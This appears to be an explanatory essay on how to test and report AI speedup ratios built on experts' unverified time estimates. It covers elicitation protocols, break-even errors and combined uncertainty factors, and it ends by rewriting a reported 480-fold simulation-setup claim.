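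The same distinction matters for time estimates made by AI models, which cost almost nothing. *WeirdML time horizons* uses language models to estimate how long people would need for a benchmark's tasks, and finds that time horizons double about every five months, compared with METR's seven. The similar growth rates are encouraging, but they don't show whether a task estimated at ten hours would take a person ten hours or three. *WeirdML time horizons* also acknowledges that one pattern in its results could be an artifact of the models' estimates. Anyone using such estimates in a speedup ratio should first compare the model's estimates with logged times for similar work.

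### Which way a baseline errs

The table applies the average errors from these studies to a claimed hundredfold speedup.

| Comparison | Estimate | Record | A claimed ratio of 100 would really be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' theses, best guess | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 164 |
| Students' theses, worst case | 48.6 days | 55.5 days | 114 |
| Observers judging another student | 8.5 days | 6.8 days | 80 |
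| Software projects, average overrun | | 30–40% over the estimate | 130–140 |
| SWE-bench, under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes | 844 |
| SWE-bench, one to four hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes | 110 |

Most rows suggest the true speedup is larger than claimed, but two of them concern dates, and the largest correction is based on four short tasks. METR's developers forecast how many hours their own work would take without AI, and their forecasts were about 5% too high on average.

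The table also leaves out the mistakes most likely to make a scientific baseline too long. An expert may give elapsed days when the comparison requires working hours. An expert asked about a type of problem may think of the hardest example, since one that took three weeks is easier to remember than four that took an afternoon each. The expert may also recall the first attempt, when half the time went on learning the software. These errors can easily outweigh ordinary underestimation. Suppose a job took 32 working hours and an expert remembers it as 24, or three eight-hour days. If researchers then convert the three days to 72 hours, the baseline is 2.25 times the true figure, even though the expert underestimated the time.

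An author can defend an unverified baseline as conservative only by showing that these experts, asked this question about this kind of work, usually answer too low. It isn't enough that people are known to underestimate how long tasks take.

### How an elicitation protocol works

Risk analysts often need numbers that nobody can measure in time, such as the chance that a dam will fail, so they have developed procedures for getting estimates from experts. Three of the best known are Roger Cooke's classical model, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) and SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. They differ mainly in how they combine the experts' answers, and all three can be used to estimate working time.

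Suppose researchers want a baseline for simulating how heat spreads through a battery pack, which an AI system sets up in 12 minutes. They begin by describing the task so precisely that a person with a stopwatch could settle the answer, and they ask for the same accuracy that the AI system achieved:

"You receive the pack's geometry, the material data and the heat output of each cell. You have used your simulation software in the past year, and you may reuse old files but may not use AI tools. How many hours would you spend at your desk, not counting time waiting for the computer, before starting a final run that gives the temperature at ten points to within one degree?"

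Next, the researchers recruit perhaps five experts and question them separately, without telling them the other experts' answers or the AI system's time. AcaWiki's *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation* summarizes similar advice, which includes keeping misleading information from estimators and making sure that group members estimate independently.

Each expert gives the lowest plausible number of hours, then the highest, then a best guess. Starting with the extremes discourages people from settling on one figure and adding a little on each side. Ranges still tend to be too narrow. InfoQ reports this for software estimates meant to be 90% certain, and the students' worst-case dates had the same weakness. IDEA therefore adds a fourth question, about how confident the expert is that the range contains the true value. If an expert answers 16, 60 and 30 hours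 with 60% confidence, the researchers can widen the range to 80% confidence by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of about 11 to 70 hours.

Under IDEA, the experts next see all the answers without names and discuss the reasons for them. This often reveals that they understood the question differently, for example because one included drawing the geometry. They then revise their answers in private, and the researchers average them. SHELF also begins with private judgments, but a facilitator then helps the group agree on a single range of probabilities that an impartial observer of the discussion could accept. Seeking agreement uses everybody's knowledge, but a confident senior colleague may sway the result more than they would sway an average.

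If the five revised best guesses are 16, 24, 30, 40 and 60 hours, their geometric mean is 31 hours and the setup ratio is about 154. If errors are independent and as large as those in METR's estimates, 80% of five-person averages would be within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, compared with a factor of four for one person's estimates. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five people share, such as remembering only projects that ended in a publication.

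Researchers can use test questions to detect a shared error. In Cooke's model, they ask each expert about ten or more quantities whose true values the researchers know but the experts don't. For simulation setup times, these could be the hours that other engineers logged while setting up similar simulations. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that they think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one. If an expert judges uncertainty well, about one true answer in ten should fall outside this range. Cooke's model gives more weight to experts whose ranges are both reliable and narrow, and very little to an expert whose ranges miss the true answer four times in ten.

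The test questions also show whether the group tends to guess too high or too low. If the experts' middle values were typically 1.5 times the logged hours, the researchers could report both the 154-fold ratio and a corrected one of about 103. This would be a simple addition to Cooke's method, which only reweights the experts. The software literature advises setting ranges from past errors, so if a third of the logged times fell outside the experts' ranges, the range around 31 hours should be wider.

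Testing five experts would take an hour or two each, while having all five do the work would take about 170 hours if their best guesses were right. Logged hours for the test questions would be hard to find, since scientists who kept such logs would have little need for self-reported baselines. Researchers may have to time people on a few of the shorter setups themselves. Those times would test the experts only on short jobs, and the SWE-bench comparison suggests that people can be far off on short tasks and close on longer ones.

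## Testing and reporting a ratio built on an unverified baseline

Few developers of AI systems formally elicit estimates or test their experts on tasks with known completion times, so readers usually get one estimate per task and no record to compare it with. Readers can still work out how wrong the estimates would have to be to overturn a conclusion, and how wide a range to put around the ratio.

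### Halving and doubling the baseline

Yang tests the 480-fold median by halving the experts' times, which gives 240, and doubling them, which gives 960. Yang concludes that the ratio remains far above 1. That is true, but the recalculation adds no evidence for it, because halving or doubling any expert times, even invented ones, halves or doubles the ratio.

HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, gives a more informative test in *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), which assesses an imaginary project called Willow. Analysts research what could go wrong and how far equipment costs could rise, then settle on increases of 20% for a bad scenario and 40% for the worst one. Willow's net benefit to society falls from £582,000 to £507,000 in the bad scenario and £432,000 in the worst. These results can't be worked out from the percentages alone, because they also depend on Willow's benefits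 and other costs.

Halving and doubling a speedup ratio is informative only if the baseline is likely to be off by about a factor of two. Yang gives no evidence that it is. About half of the estimates that METR compared with timed work were off by more than a factor of two, though an average over many tasks should be closer. The median ratio is about 152 when calculated in working hours, well below the tested range of 240 to 960. Halving and doubling 152 gives a range of 76 to 304.

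Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) would not count Yang's test as a sensitivity analysis. For *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, they reviewed highly cited papers on mathematical models and discarded those that varied only one input. They define a sensitivity analysis as dividing the uncertainty in a result among its sources, and an *uncertainty analysis* as measuring the result's overall uncertainty. Yang's test does neither, because it varies a single input by an arbitrary amount.

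### Break-even errors

The break-even error is more useful because it starts from the conclusion. For a simple ratio, it is the reported ratio divided by the minimum ratio the conclusion requires.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing spending proposals, has a similar concept called a *switching value*, the value a key variable would have to reach for an option to stop being value for money. Officials must at least run a sensitivity analysis and calculate switching values for their preferred option, and show the results alongside their appraisal. Willow needs an initial investment of £2 million and stops being worthwhile at £2.58 million, an overrun of 29%. Whether that margin is enough depends on how much similar projects overrun. If Willow were a software project, the average overrun of 30–40% would mean it was no longer worthwhile.

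The table gives break-even errors for Yang's 12 development problems.

| Conclusion | Published median of 480 | Median of 152 in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Setup is at least 100 times faster | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Setup is at least 10 times faster | 48 | 15 |
| Setup is faster at all | 480 | 152 |

The claim that setup is faster is safe, because it would fail only if a job that an expert estimated at three working days would really take the expert less than ten minutes. The claim of a tenfold gain is nearly as safe. If every expert estimate is halved, all 12 problems still have ratios of 48 or more in working hours. A claim of at least a hundredfold gain is fragile, because the same halving leaves only three problems at 100 or above and lowers the median to 76.

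METR's comparison of estimated and timed tasks can give rough probabilities for these factors. Suppose the median of 152 could be as far off as a single estimate in METR's data, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. Then there is about a one in three chance that it is too high by more than a factor of 1.5, and about a one in 200 chance that it is too high by more than a factor of 15.

The phrase "two orders of magnitude" makes the hundredfold claim harder to test because it has more than one meaning. If it means at least 100, the median of 152 qualifies only narrowly. If it means that 100 is the nearest power of ten, the median would still qualify if it were overstated by up to 4.8-fold, but the published 480 is too large to qualify. Authors can avoid this confusion by giving the threshold as a number.

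The break-even error also depends on which hours the ratio includes. For the outside tasks, comparing 11 minutes with three working days gives a setup ratio of 131. Including three hours of checking lowers the ratio to 7.5, and adding the time for an expert to redo the eight tasks in 72 that failed lowers it to 4.1. The system then saves no time if the expert actually needs less than about three and a half hours, rather than the reported 24, so the break-even error is 6.7. This is larger than 4.1 because a shorter expert time also makes the failures quicker to redo. An overstatement by a factor of 6.7 is unlikely, but much more plausible than one of 131.

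### Combining several errors

An expert's reported time can be wrong in several ways at once. The expert may misremember the hours, may have had much more or less practice than the people who will use the AI system, or may have included work that the system's measured time excludes. A range for the ratio has to reflect the combined effect of these errors.

Known mistakes should be corrected before the remaining uncertainties are combined. The US standards agency NIST assumes that people have done this for every significant systematic effect they recognise. If Yang's experts meant working days, the calculation should start from 152. In that case, keeping 480 and widening the range to allow for the 24-hour days would leave the range centred on a number known to be too high.

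The remaining errors multiply the ratio, so they add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that a *95% factor* of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the 95% factors for three independent errors, the overall factor F is given by

ln F = √((ln F₁)² + (ln F₂)² + (ln F₃)²)

This assumes that each error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. *What fraction of cellular DNA turnover becomes cfDNA?*, a study of DNA fragments in blood, uses the same rule for quantities known only roughly. Slob (1994) points out in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* that a desk calculator is enough for such calculations. Chemists call F the *uncertainty factor*, and the Analytical Methods Committee's *Why do we need the uncertainty factor?* (2019) presents it as especially suitable for large uncertainties, such as those above 20%.

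The factors in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for Yang's experts.

| Source of error | 95% factor | Evidence that could set it | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' memory or judgment, averaged over the problems | 2 | Timing people on some of the same setups | 22% |
| Experts' practice compared with that of the intended users | 3 | Asking how often each expert had used the software | 56% |
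| What the experts' hours covered, and how accurate their results were | 2 | Asking which work each expert counted | 22% |

The overall factor is about 4.4, so the ratio of 152 becomes a range of roughly 35 to 660. The whole range is above 10, but it extends well below 100. The factor of 3 for practice is a guess, but not an extreme one. In the GEOS trial, the times for a newcomer and an experienced user differed at least sixfold, which is a factor of about 2.4 on either side of the midpoint.

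The last column of the table is a sensitivity analysis in Saltelli and colleagues' sense, showing how much settling each question would reduce the variance of the ratio's logarithm. The largest reduction would come from settling the question of practice. If Yang's paper had reported how experienced each expert was and which users the ratio was meant for, that source of error would largely disappear. The overall factor would drop to about 2.7, and the range around 152 would narrow to between 57 and 405. The midpoint would probably move too.

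An uncertainty factor needs a stated probability that the true value lies within it. In the study of DNA fragments, a factor of 2 means a 68% chance that the true value is between half and double the estimate, which is equivalent to a 95% chance that it is within a factor of about 4. If the three factors in the table were also 68% factors, the 95% range for the ratio would run from about 8 to 2,700, so even the tenfold claim would be in some doubt.

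The calculation also assumes that the errors are unrelated, but they may not be. An expert who recalls their hardest project may overstate the hours and also picture a more accurate result than the system produced. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the overall factor would rise from 4.4 to 7.7, and the range would widen to about 20 to 1,170. NIST's rule includes terms for such correlations, but authors would need evidence to estimate their size.

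### Changing one input at a time

A common shortcut is to move each input to its lowest and highest value while holding the others fixed, then report the most extreme results. In this example, the largest single factor is 3, so the shortcut gives a range of 51 to 456. That is narrower than 35 to 660 because it leaves out every case in which two or three errors move the ratio in the same direction.

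Saltelli and colleagues use a cube to show the problem with changing one input at a time. Each of three inputs varies along one dimension of the cube, and the best guess is at the centre. This method can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme. All the points it reaches lie on or inside a sphere that fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills 0.25% of the space.

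Of the 280 papers that Saltelli and colleagues reviewed, 34% varied one input at a time in their sensitivity analysis and 41% varied the inputs together. The rest had no sensitivity analysis or didn't make the method clear. Following the economist Edward Leamer, Saltelli and colleagues suggest that one reason researchers avoid varying the inputs together is that an honest calculation can produce an inconveniently wide range. The developer of an AI system with a headline claim of a 480-fold speedup would have the same reason to avoid it.

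Saltelli and colleagues accept changing one input at a time for linear models. The logarithm of a setup ratio is a sum of terms, so this method correctly shows which source of error matters most, although it understates their combined effect. For the whole task, it can also mislead about which input matters. An analyst who held the failure rate at zero would not notice that the expert's estimate matters much less once an expert has to redo the failures.

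Multiplying the factors gives the opposite extreme. In the example, 2 × 3 × 2 is 12, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 13 to 1,800. If each factor is a firm limit, these are *bounds*, meaning that the ratio can't fall outside them, however the errors are related. If each is a 95% factor, the ratio has at least an 85% chance of being in that range, because each of the three factors has at most a 5% chance of being exceeded.

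Bounds require fewer assumptions than a probability range, but they don't show which values inside them are likely, such as whether 150 is more likely than 1,500. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* describes a similar dispute over safe limits for chemicals. Some researchers argue that multiplying several worst-case factors makes the limits too cautious. The probabilistic alternative needs an accurate distribution for each factor and for any correlations, and the choice of distribution can change the conclusion.

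*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from work for the European Food Safety Authority, covers both approaches, along with simulation by random sampling. With evidence as thin as Yang's, an author could reasonably publish the bounds as well as the probability range. If even the bounds support a conclusion, as 13 to 1,800 supports a gain of at least tenfold, the choice of distribution doesn't affect that conclusion.

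### Errors that more tasks cannot remove

Estimating more tasks reduces only some of the error. On a natural logarithmic scale, the variance of an average over n tasks is

σ² = σ_shared² + σ_separate² / n

Here σ_separate is the spread of errors that differ from task to task, and σ_shared is the spread of an error that affects every task in the same way. Separate errors tend to cancel because an expert who overestimates the baseline for one task may underestimate it for the next. Adding more tasks to the study does not reduce a shared error.

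With errors as large as those in METR's data, an estimate for a single task has a 95% factor of about 8. If the errors are independent, the average over 12 tasks has a factor of 1.8, and the average over 58 has a factor of 1.3. Adding an error shared by all the estimates, with a 95% factor of 2, raises the factor for 12 tasks to 2.5. Increasing the tasks from 12 to 1,000 would then lower it only to 2.0.

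Yang's 24-hour days are an extreme case of a shared error, and they would inflate the ratios just as much if the study had 10,000 tasks. Other shared errors are harder to notice, such as all the experts including the time they spent learning the software in their estimates.

Some errors are shared by only part of the sample. Each of Yang's 12 outside scientists submitted six tasks, and a scientist who counts hours generously probably does so on all six. The 58 successful tasks therefore contain less independent information than 58 tasks from 58 people. Lijo simulated a similar problem with 16 workers who did 15 tasks each. Treating all the tasks as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 88% of the time.

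Researchers need an outside measurement to detect an error shared by all the experts. For Yang, the cheapest first test would be to time people on the three easiest development problems. The experts estimated one day for a standard heat equation, one and a half for light passing through a slit and two for the waveguide. If these estimates are right, three practised people could each set up all three problems in a combined 13.5 working days, at a cost of about $16,000 at $150 an hour. If the estimates are much too long, the test would cost much less. The result would not show how long a turbulent flow problem takes to set up, but a threefold overstatement on all the easy problems would cast doubt on the experts' other estimates.

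If even that isn't feasible, a panel could estimate the size of the shared error. In *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides*, experts judged the factor by which a calculated safety margin might be off. They agreed on 0.4 as the lowest plausible value. Later, they settled on a 20% chance that the factor was below 1, although their individual answers varied widely. Simulation experts could similarly judge how far Yang's baselines are from the truth. Their estimate would still be an opinion, but readers could see how large an error the panel had allowed for and why.

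### What to report

Readers need certain details to make these calculations. The table lists them, along with what Yang's paper provides for the 480-fold figure.

| What to report | In Yang's paper |
|---|---|
| The exact question put to the experts | A definition of the expert's time, but not the wording of the question |
| How many experts answered, and their experience with the task and the software | 15 people, but not who estimated which development problem |
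| Whether times are active or elapsed, and how long a day and a week are | Days and weeks, converted at 24 hours and seven days without explanation |
| Where each clock starts and stops, and how accurate the result must be | From request to first validated solution for the system; a "comparable result" for the expert |
| Setup time and compute time separately, with and without AI | A statement that both times exclude computing, but no compute times for the experts |
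| Failures, and the time to redo them | Full counts of failures, but no time to redo them |
| Time a person spends checking and repairing | An estimate of two to four hours of checking by hand, left out of the ratio |
| The raw times for every task | One time with and one without the system for each development problem |
| Break-even errors for the main conclusions | None |

Most of these details would take a sentence each. The raw times are the most valuable, because readers who disagree with an assumption can replace it and recalculate. Yang deserves credit for publishing them, since the 24-hour days would be much harder to find from the median alone. If several experts estimate the same task, the paper should give each answer, because an average doesn't show how much they disagreed.

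Gao and colleagues gave no speedup for their particle-physics project because a team can't recover some details after a project ends. A team that hopes to claim a speedup should log hours from the first day, including the hours people spend correcting the AI system.

### Whether a disclosed estimate is good enough

Lijo has published a stricter, ten-point checklist for claims about time saved. Under it, authors should state which average they used and which tasks and workers it covers. They should have someone audit the finished work from both conditions without knowing which work involved AI, and report the cost of running the AI system separately from the time. They should also fix the analysis in advance and state how small an effect the study could detect. The checklist requires observed times both with and without AI and doesn't accept self-reports as a substitute, so no version of the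 480-fold claim would meet it.

Lijo supports this rule with METR's first experiment, in which developers misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points. But the same developers' forecasts of their hours without AI were nearly right on average. The experiment is therefore a good reason to reject answers to "how much faster were you?", but a weaker one to reject every estimate of hours.

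Cost is another objection. Lijo describes the checklist as inexpensive and mostly bookkeeping, which is true of many items. But timing experts on all 58 of Yang's fully successful outside tasks would cost about $209,000, at three working days per task and $150 an hour. Timing a sample would be far cheaper, so the cost of a full baseline doesn't excuse timing none.

Lijo's own experiment with AI reviewers also uses an assumed time. Lijo counted the reviewers' lookups and allowed three minutes for each, which gave a saving of 21 minutes of checking per brief for overtrusting reviewers. A reader who thinks a lookup takes one minute can recalculate the saving as seven minutes. The assumption does little harm because Lijo states it and counts the lookups exactly.

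HM Treasury's *The Green Book* covers how officials should value things that have no market price, such as a park. It warns that people's statements about what they would pay are often biased or inconsistent, and allows officials to use them only if there is no robust evidence from what people actually do. A similar rule would suit speedup claims. An author could use an expert's estimate where timing is impractical, as long as the paper labels it clearly and gives its break-even error.

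Whether an estimate is good enough then depends on the decision. A laboratory considering Yang's system may only need to know that setup is probably at least ten times faster. An untimed baseline is enough for that, because the break-even error is about 15. A company that wants to advertise a hundredfold gain has a break-even error of 1.5 and should time some experts. Anyone who claims a small speedup, such as the 1.39-fold figure for GPT-5 on GDPval, should do the same, since ordinary estimation error could reverse the result.

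Lijo's checklist also rightly requires strong evidence before a study leaves out checking. The evidence is a run of independently audited results with no errors, and the number needed is about three divided by the error rate the user can accept. A user who can accept one wrong simulation in 100 would need about 300 clean results. Yang's outside test had one wrong answer in 72 tasks. The CT test produced 200 reconstructions without a flag, but the system audited them itself.

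### The 480-fold claim rewritten

Yang's introduction reports a median gain in setup time of about 480-fold "relative to expert workflows". The evidence in the paper supports a longer and more modest statement:

On the 12 problems used to develop it, the system took a median of 13 minutes to reach a solution that passed its own checks. Experts estimated that the setup work would take between one day and two weeks, but nobody timed them. If they meant eight-hour days and five-day weeks, the median ratio of expert setup time to system time is about 150. The gain would still be at least tenfold unless the estimates were about 15 times too long, but they are too uncertain to establish a hundredfold gain. The ratio also leaves out the time people need to check results and redo failures. In a separate test on 72 tasks from outside scientists, the system produced no correct solution for eight.
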